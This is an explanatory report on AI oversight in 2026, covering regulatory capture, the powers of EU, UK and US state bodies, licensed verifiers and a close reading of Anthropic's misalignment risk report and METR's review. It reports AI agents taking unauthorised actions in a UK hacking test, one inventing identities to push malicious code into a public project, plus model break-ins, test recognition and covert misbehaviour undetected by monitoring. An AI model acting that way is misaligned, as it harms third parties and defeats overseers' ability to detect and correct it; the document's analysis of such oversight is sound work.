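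In the classic version of the theory, established companies seek heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this irrelevant in an industry where a training run can cost a billion dollars.

Industry influence can reach an overseer in at least four ways:

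- Lobbying. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission.
- Dependence on industry's information. Companies choose what to reveal, and can offer their own safety policies as the template for a law. They can also steer a debate into technical detail, where they hold most of the data.
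- Shared staff. People who write the first AI rules become valuable to the companies those rules cover. Two interviewees independently mentioned a former high-level French official who helped to found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it.
- Shared outlook. Officials may come to see a question as the industry does without anyone paying them, because they admire its engineers or enjoy the company of its chief executives.

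Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, came up as an important channel in 15 of them, and lobbying and similar advocacy in 13. Influence through academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten.

Most interviewees nonetheless did not think that American AI policy was captured. But the sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the interviews predate almost all AI regulation. By contrast, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call the industry's control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

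In September 2026 the White House favoured letting the industry regulate itself, which is close to what the interviewees had feared. But this counts as capture only if the policy harms the public and industry influence caused it. An administration that dislikes regulation in general might have chosen the same policy without any influence from AI companies.

#### What companies tell agencies in public

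American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before finalizing it, so this channel of influence leaves a written record. Scholars have worried about "information capture", in which companies win by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments, kept 2,664 substantive ones, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters. Among comments of equal length, businesses gave less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran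 and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

Counting citations doesn't show which comments changed a rule, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues discuss found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A developer who says a test is unworkable, without citing anything, may persuade an official more than a professor who cites forty references. The study left out more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, so it provides little evidence of how well agencies hear the general public. It also can't detect agenda-setting, which happens before an agency decides what to ask. Its result is compatible with what Wei and colleagues heard, and suggests that the private channels deserve more attention than the public one.

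Accusing a regulator of capture can be a lobbying tactic. A LessWrong post, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses that name for industry interests that allege capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some corporate accusations are sincere. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to say which policy it produced, whom the policy harms and how the influence worked.

### Politicians, advocates and lack of skill

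Besides being captured by industry, an overseer can serve the politicians in office instead of the public, and its purpose can change when they do. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or free speech. A few months later, a new American administration removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute. Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, but people who rely on an institute should check what it currently covers.

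The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show a similar problem. A tip from Amazon reportedly led to them. The tip may have been accurate and the controls may have been justified, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

Advocates can sway an overseer too. Officials drawn mainly from groups that fear an AI catastrophe might neglect discrimination or fraud, and the reverse might also happen. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), critics were already saying by 2024 that the first institutes specialised too narrowly. Other critics thought the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

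Other overseers are honest but ill-equipped. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed described how Facebook's system let advertisers target housing ads by race. The expert said technology companies broke rules of this kind for up to ten years because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to act.

Regulators' efforts to gain expertise can bring capture back. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely in industries that change quickly, where companies know more than their regulators and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, who mostly work at those companies. Hiring experts into government is better than borrowing them, but they often come from the same companies and may want to go back. The usual answer is to hire them anyway, pay them properly and apply strict rules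 when they leave.

The existing rules on officials moving to companies apply to public servants in general. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but mostly doesn't stop them from taking a job there. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and their institution can forbid those jobs. The British government can make senior officials wait before taking some posts.

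### Which bodies can compel and which must ask

This is the position in December 2026.

| Body | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? | Who pays for it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No | Taxpayers | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, it relies on agreements | No, but other parts of the government have used export controls | Taxpayers | None |
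| EU AI Office | Yes, it can demand documents and evaluate a model | Yes, within the EU, through the European Commission | EU budget | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Only to the reports that SB 53 requires, plus ordinary legal investigation | No | State budget | $1 million per violation |
| New York: DIGIT and attorney general, from 1 January 2027 | Only to the registration and reports that the RAISE Act requires, plus ordinary legal investigation | No | Fees on large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

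#### The European Union

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. It supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

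The office does less well on independence. It is a department of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. Having one body both promote and police an industry was one of the warning signs in the history of self-checking industries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The office has had enforcement powers for four months, which is too short a time to show whether it would use them against a large company.

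#### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models by agreement with their developers. It has also published findings critical of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those findings show technical skill but are weak evidence of independence, since an American agency risks very little by criticising a Chinese company. A finding that embarrassed a large American developer would be stronger evidence.

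Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can sue developers that break the law. The office is known mainly for handling wildfires and earthquakes, so it is reasonable to ask whether it has enough expertise in software. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

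New York's RAISE Act is similar but has its own specialist staff. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes two bodies. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, handles registration and incident reports and can impose some penalties. A new unit under the attorney general will bring cases in court, including over false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. That last power helps anyone deciding how far to believe a framework, because a developer that lies about following it risks being taken to court.

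The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties and pay fees that fund the oversight, so no single company can cut off its funding. The weak point is staffing. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September, and the attorney general's unit was still hiring in November.

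The penalties are small. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour, New York's highest fine for a repeat violation would cost about 80 minutes of revenue, and the EU's highest fine would cost 11 days. A lawsuit also brings publicity and forces a company to hand over documents, which may worry executives more than the fine.

Outsiders will see little of what New York learns. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy can encourage honest reporting, and publishing some reports would help attackers. But NASA publishes what pilots report and protects them by removing their names. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential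 reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators share information, but it would not help the public.

The law's definition of an incident covers cases where losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 hurt nobody physically, so similar events might not have to be reported under those parts of the law. Illness and injury are sensible priorities, but aviation learned most from near-misses.

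### The UK institute's record

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the former UK prime minister who created AISI, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI can test companies' models but can't force companies to provide them. It gets access under voluntary agreements, the Australian newspaper Shepparton News reported in its coverage of the July incident. This has worked better than one might expect. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

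In October the British government announced measures against AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). The planned changes give nobody new powers until they take effect.

#### The December report on OpenAI's models

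On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

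The report openly discloses that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start, all of which weaken its result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability but not that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a real company. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, although even that would be alarming.

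The report is weaker evidence of AISI's independence than its bluntness suggests. AISI said its results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, and developers can benefit from looking formidable, as sceptics said about Mythos. Results that contradicted OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

AISI tests models with developers' consent and could not have delayed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, though nothing suggests that it wanted to. It had four days in mid-November to test the model, and OpenAI launched it later that month, before the public could read AISI's findings.

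#### The August report on its own test

AISI's published account of the incident in its own hacking test in July is a better guide to its candour, because it includes details that an institution worried about its reputation might have left out. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

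The totals understate how often one model misbehaved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, about one in five, compared with 10 of 122 runs overall, but readers have to work out the Mythos 5 figure themselves. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left material that later agents found and used, and AISI had configured the task wrongly in some of them.

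AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity was caught only by general security monitoring.

AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring and review how it designs tests, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests in the meantime. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made the changes and could resume most of its work. By its own account, then, AISI kept its promise within about two months. It had also said it would add checks that tasks were set up correctly, but the December test still contained a setup error. The later error was probably less dangerous, and AISI disclosed it, but it is still fair to question how competently the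 institute sets up tests.

In August AISI said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. METR is skilled and has criticised powerful companies, but it receives money from AISI, which raises the same question as a developer paying its auditor. A review by Parliament's spending watchdog, or by an assessor with no AISI funding, would offer financial independence from AISI that METR can't.

The institute is therefore candid and skilled but has little legal power. It makes sense to believe its published findings, though a company can decline to be tested.

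### Private verifiers under public licence

Governments that lack skilled staff could license private experts. The usual name for them is independent verification organisations. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. A legislature decides which risks and which AI systems need checking.
2. A public body licenses organisations that can show expertise, independence and sound methods.
3. A licensed verifier examines a developer's system against set requirements and issues a finding, favourable or not.
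4. The public body inspects the verifiers and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers. Developers could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies, and in return would get protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed verifiers, and says the views in the paper are personal.

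Competition could produce better methods, or it could push verifiers to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the precedents are worrying. American regulators officially recognised the big credit rating agencies, yet before 2008 those agencies gave generous ratings to the issuers who paid them. Accepting liability is also a strong signal of a company's honesty, and protection from lawsuits weakens it. If a verifier then makes a mistake, someone harmed by a user's misuse may have nobody with money to sue. The argument for this protection is that companies might not volunteer without it, but a compulsory scheme would make it unnecessary.

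#### What the states have passed

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the laws so far:

- California passed SB 813 in September 2026. Would-be verifiers need a designation from a state agency by 2028, but no developer has to use one. A companion law makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029.
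- Connecticut began a pilot in which the state can select up to five verifiers.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the only one of these laws that makes developers submit to an outside check.
- Virginia asked a state commission to study whether the idea would work there.

Licences for verifiers are coming before most of the duties to use them. A company that chooses a California-designated verifier in 2028 will deserve some credit for the gesture, but a company with something bad to hide can choose not to use one. In Illinois, the questions will be who picks the auditor and who pays.

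#### Who inspects the inspectors

Kalkar and colleagues want a designation and oversight body, either inside a regulator or standing alone, to decide who qualifies as a verifier and check that verifiers keep meeting the standard. It would do for AI auditors what the accounting oversight board does for the auditors of listed companies. A compulsory fee pays for that board, which suggests an AI equivalent could be independent too. But the board's inspectors keep finding careless work, so oversight may not be enough to make audits reliable.

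They also argue that verifiers should not decide which risks deserve regulation, since that would let private experts make a political choice. Each finding should cover one defined system in one defined use. A model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They think today's proposals focus too much on catastrophic risk from frontier models and too little on ordinary harm where people use AI.

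They warn more bluntly that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which leaves it open to "industry and ideological capture". They think embedded assessors make this worse, because the practice makes working inside a company on its terms seem normal. The critique fits OpenAI's programme better than METR's work at Anthropic, where METR published criticism of the company.

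All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a wider remit would create more work for evaluators. Very few people can assess frontier models, and if they also had to cover hiring software and hospital systems, fewer would be available for the most dangerous models. Different verifiers could assess frontier models and these other systems, but the licensing body would then need to understand both.

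### Federal proposals in the United States

No federal statute yet gives an American agency the kind of power over AI models that the European Commission has, and the proposals differ mainly in how close they would come to it. The mildest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between AI companies and the administration rather than an Act of Congress. Such agreements normally carry no fines, although a company that lied publicly about keeping its commitments could face action for deceiving customers.

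OpenAI says its embedded assessors meet its commitments under the accord, but someone other than OpenAI should decide whether they do. An accord deserves more trust than the unmonitored White House commitments of 2023 only if it names a checker and the checker's findings are published.

Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals in Congress that would create licensed verifiers. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, would make CAISI the main licensing body for organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. Either would give a public body a licensing power that CAISI now lacks, but would place it under the Department of Commerce, whose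 priorities can change with each president.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would do less. Stanciuc reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Calvin criticised Anthropic for both this and the hurdle for blocking a model.

The objection about courts concerns who bears the burden of proof. METR found that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out misalignment, which falls far short of proving that a catastrophe is imminent. Under the draft, the government would apparently have to let such a model go ahead. Drug companies, by contrast, must show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it. Defenders of the draft can reply that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a similar rule for AI could block every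 frontier model.

Anthropic also has a reason beyond self-interest to want a judge involved. In June the government in effect shut down two of its models, reportedly on a tip from a competitor. Involving a court would make it harder for the government to make that sort of decision for a bad reason. It would also be slower, so a compromise might let an agency halt a release for a few weeks while it makes its case to a judge.

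Anthropic defended the draft as an incomplete version of its proposals but conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The bill's wording on state laws could matter more than anything else in it. One national rule has advantages over fifty state ones, and a federal agency could afford better experts than most states. But the fines in California and New York are among the few penalties in American law specifically for frontier developers that break their safety promises. A bill that removed them without giving a federal agency equivalent powers would leave the public relying more on what the companies agree to do.

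## One safety claim judged from start to finish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low". The rating applies to the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic explained its reasoning over dozens of pages, critics went through the argument claim by claim, and METR reviewed it in October, so outsiders have more material for judging this claim than they do for most claims of this kind. But no single test can confirm a conclusion about risk.

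### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic calls a model misaligned when a reasonable person who fully understood the processing that shapes its output would find that processing unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. By this definition, a scheming model is misaligned even if its output looks harmless. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that a model making an honest mistake is not misaligned.

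The claim is narrower than the word "misalignment" might suggest. Anthropic considered cases in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. It listed eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting the data used to train later models, and interfering with decisions in a major government. The claim does not cover sloppy code. Anthropic assessed automated research and biological and chemical weapons separately, and left hacking out of its main categories. The argument is mostly about two models, Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use.

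A narrower version of the claim would be that, on 15 July 2026, the expected catastrophic harm from deliberate tampering by Mythos 5 or Model 2 was low. Evidence of such tampering would count against it, as would evidence that the models could tamper without Anthropic noticing. The word "low" is still vague, because two people can agree that a risk is low when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in ten thousand.

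### The eight supporting claims

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, which in plain words are:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly, without Anthropic noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about does little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that would appear across many situations, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed because it appears only in particular circumstances does little expected harm.
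5. If known or circumstance-specific misalignment began to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably limit the harm.
6. If widespread misalignment that Anthropic had missed began to cause one, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm.
7. The eight routes cover the danger well enough.
8. The risk from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

The claim about covert misbehaviour matters most. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic has not seen the bad behaviour, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it if it had happened. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

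Anthropic breaks each risk down into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the models cannot misbehave covertly, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 2% and safeguards miss 20% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.4% of the full damage. If the models can misbehave covertly, both figures rise together, say to 20% and 80%, and the expected harm is 16% of the full damage.

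Someone who is 90% sure that the models lack this ability should expect harm of 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 2% of the full damage. That is five times what someone who is certain should expect, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 10% chance that the claim about covert misbehaviour is wrong. Better evidence for the other seven claims would barely change the total.

#### The limitations Anthropic lists

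Anthropic names four limitations of its argument:

- The models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Most of these are reasons Anthropic might fail to notice a problem, so they weaken the claim on which the other claims depend. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but Mowshowitz complains that the company several times concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

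He also rejects the claim that the eight routes are enough. A company that explains how it has dealt with eight dangers has shown little about a ninth it did not think of. He thinks the harm from OpenAI's models in the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack was mostly incidental to what the models were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's categories are built around intentional harm. His objection to the sixth claim also seems right. If severe misalignment were widespread and Anthropic had missed it, the company would have badly misunderstood its own models, and it would be odd to rely on it to contain the damage.

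Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that current models probably lack strong covert abilities, though he expects this to become less true over time.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

In its February report, Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change in rating to the recent break-ins by Anthropic's models. But according to Mowshowitz, who examined the argument in much more detail, Anthropic thought its claims about the eight routes still supported "very low" and chose "low" out of caution, because its uncertainty had increased.

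The accounts are compatible, since the break-ins are a good reason to be less certain. But a reader of the news story might conclude that Anthropic had found its models more dangerous, when the company was mainly expressing less confidence in its own assessment. SiliconANGLE also describes the category as covering smaller hazards, although Anthropic's claim is about catastrophes. Anyone who plans to act on a rating should check the wording in the original document.

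Mowshowitz noticed a simpler problem with the "very low" rating. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so an overall risk that includes it cannot be "very low".

A worse rating goes only slightly against Anthropic's commercial interest, because "low" did not oblige the company to stop anything. Other admissions in the report were probably more damaging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one admitted failure, which lasted eleven months. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had at one point failed to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

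These admissions are evidence of Anthropic's honesty, but they weaken its case that it would notice misbehaviour. The break-ins weaken it too. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. But the break-ins don't refute the claim, because Anthropic may watch its own staff's use of the models more closely than it watched the hacking tests in which the break-ins happened.

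### METR's October review

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review on 20 October. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for evaluators, so they could not check the company's evidence against its records.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company, mostly to wording, and did not change its conclusions. Readers can't know whether METR would have written a harsher review without the veto, but the published review is harsh enough to make this seem unlikely.

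METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR had a much lower opinion of the argument. It found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public one also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR compared public and private versions of the section on research speed, and the public wording was again more reassuring. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's public statements about its own safeguards.

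METR's reason for agreeing also affects how long the claim will hold. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, Anthropic could apply them to its next model and expect some of the protection to carry over. It can't expect that from limited capabilities, because it is working to make its models more capable. Neither the rating nor METR's agreement automatically applies to the models Anthropic has released since July.

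#### Whether models behave better or recognise tests

In its March review of an earlier report, METR had already worried that models' awareness of being tested weakened Anthropic's assessment of their alignment. The question came up again three days after the October review, when Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the July incident in AISI's hacking test. That incident mostly involved Mythos 5, one of the two models behind the August rating. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described the analysis of the incident's records as still to come.

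XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the analyses by Anthropic and AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved the most aggressively of the models compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If they were, the improvement is weak evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use, and an assessor who relied on the same tests would be misled too.

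### Why two agreeing documents are not two pieces of evidence

METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the two judgments are not fully independent. METR worked from Anthropic's report, so any evidence missing from the report was also missing from METR's review.

Suppose that companies make 1,000 claims like Anthropic's, of which 800 are true and 200 are false, and that they publish reports supporting 760 of the true ones and 100 of the false ones. A reader who sees only a company's report should think the claim 88% likely to be true, because 760 of the 860 supported claims are.

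If a reviewer that gathers its own evidence agrees with 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, it endorses 684 of the 760 true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones. A claim that both documents support is then about 96% likely to be true.

Suppose instead that the reviewer reads only the company's report. In 80 of the 100 false cases, the mistake doesn't show in the report, so the reviewer agrees 72 times, the same rate as for true claims. In the other 20, the mistake is visible, and the reviewer agrees six times. It endorses 78 of the 100 false claims in total, along with the same 684 true ones. Its endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 88% to about 90%.

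| Evidence the reader has | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's report alone | 760 | 100 | 88% |
| Report and a review based on it | 684 | 78 | 90% |
| Report and an independent review | 684 | 30 | 96% |

The real case is a little better than the middle row, because METR read examples that the public could not see and its staff know from earlier work roughly what Anthropic's models can do. In May, METR found Anthropic's evidence for a different conclusion inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. That agreement was closer to an independent judgment. In November, with much fuller access, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it was reviewing the section on automated research, which makes a separate argument.

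METR's criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement, because a reviewer can confirm from a company's report alone that the argument has a gap, but can't confirm that nothing is missing. Reading the whole review should therefore make someone slightly more confident that the risk was low in July, and much less confident that Anthropic has shown it.

The August report also includes a review of Anthropic's alignment assessment, written by its model Claude. Claude raised a sensible worry that Anthropic may have trained its models in ways that make them do well on the assessment. The review adds almost nothing as a second opinion, since Claude is Anthropic's product and the subject of the claim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote, and he thought it should next time.

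### How sure a person needs to be

Whether 90% is enough depends on the decision. Let B be the benefit of relying on the claim if it is true, L the loss from relying on it if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. On average, relying on the claim is worth p × B − (1 − p) × L, and not relying on it is worth nothing. Relying is the better choice when

p > L / (B + L)

The same evidence can justify everyday use of a model but not a high-stakes decision, because the bar rises as the loss grows relative to the benefit. If the loss equals the benefit, the bar is 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the bar is 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. In the invented example, the company's report alone would be enough when the loss is four times the benefit, because the bar there is 80%. At nine times, the report with a dependent review falls just short, but the report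 with an independent review is enough.

The rule's B and L should include effects on other people as well as on the person deciding. p must be the probability of the claim that the decision depends on, which may not be the claim the company made. Nobody knows p to the nearest percentage point, so an estimate close to the threshold is a reason to get more evidence before deciding.

Limiting the damage also lowers the bar. If staff check each of a model's suggestions before acting on it, the loss from a false claim might fall from nine times the benefit to twice the benefit, which lowers the bar from 90% to 67%. Taking precautions like this is often easier than getting better evidence about the model.

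### Verdicts for three readers

Anthropic's claim was probably true of its July models, but the company's report did not prove it. The claim is becoming less useful as newer models replace the ones it covered. The right response to this differs from reader to reader.

An ordinary user who wants help with emails or homework can reasonably use Claude. The claim hardly affects this decision, because one person's emails do almost nothing to make a catastrophe more or less likely, and refusing to use the model would not protect that person from one. The claim doesn't cover the risks that do matter to such a user, such as wrong answers and careless handling of private information, so the user should still check anything important. This verdict should change if the released product is confirmed to have deliberately acted against its users, particularly if Anthropic knew and kept quiet, but not if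 the rating is only reworded again.

A hospital buying a system built on Claude should give the claim very little weight. Anthropic's rating concerns deliberate sabotage on a catastrophic scale, and a model could meet that standard while misreading a drug dose. The model on offer may also date from after July. The hospital could reasonably use the system where staff check the output and the software cannot alter records by itself, but this report does not justify giving it unsupervised control over treatment. To change that verdict, the hospital would need tests of the exact product on its own kind of work, by an assessor the seller did not choose. It would also help if the seller accepted liability for errors. A bad result in a similar hospital would be a reason to restrict the system further.

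A legislator should accept that the July models probably posed a low risk of this kind, but should not cite the rating as a reason to leave the law unchanged. A law has to work for years, and METR's agreement depended mainly on limits that may disappear with the next model. Relying wrongly on the claim could also cause enormous harm, and this evidence is far too weak to justify that risk. However, METR's criticism does not prove imminent danger or justify banning the July models.

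The withheld examples would be the most useful new evidence for a legislator, and a committee or agency could read them in confidence. Cotra argues that people need a shared understanding of what companies now do about the risk of losing control of AI, and how well it works, before they can discuss safety standards. If an outside assessor with full access planted known problems and Anthropic's monitoring reliably caught them, the legislator could put more trust in the company's next rating. If the assessor found that a current model could misbehave without Anthropic noticing, most of the August argument would fail, and the case for binding limits on how companies use such models internally would be much stronger. A law could require developers to tell the government as soon as they stop believing that their models are unable to misbehave unnoticed.

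## Helping people who cannot check for themselves

Judging Anthropic's claim took a risk report, an outside review and some arithmetic. Most people don't have the time or background for that, so they rely on somebody who has looked into it for them or on a general impression of AI companies, which in late 2026 was poor.

### Where public trust stands

Several surveys have asked Americans about trust in slightly different ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) asked about businesses that use AI. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, reported on leaders of technology companies in general. Anthropic (2026) hired the pollster YouGov to run a much larger survey.

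| Survey | Date | Who answered | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Ludwig | November 2026 | US adults | Confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33%, the lowest of the groups Pew asked about |
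| Gallup | 2026 | Americans | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Anthropic | November and December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |

Anthropic's figure is probably the lowest because its question was the most demanding. People can think a company is honest and still not want it to make decisions for everyone. Anthropic published the survey in June 2026, but the interviews ended in December 2025, before the arguments over Mythos and the disclosure of the break-ins. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, and its post about the survey also promotes its policy proposals. But there is little reason to doubt the result, which is unflattering to AI companies and roughly in line with other polls.

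People who distrust the companies tend to want someone else to check them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, TechRound reports that 89% of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

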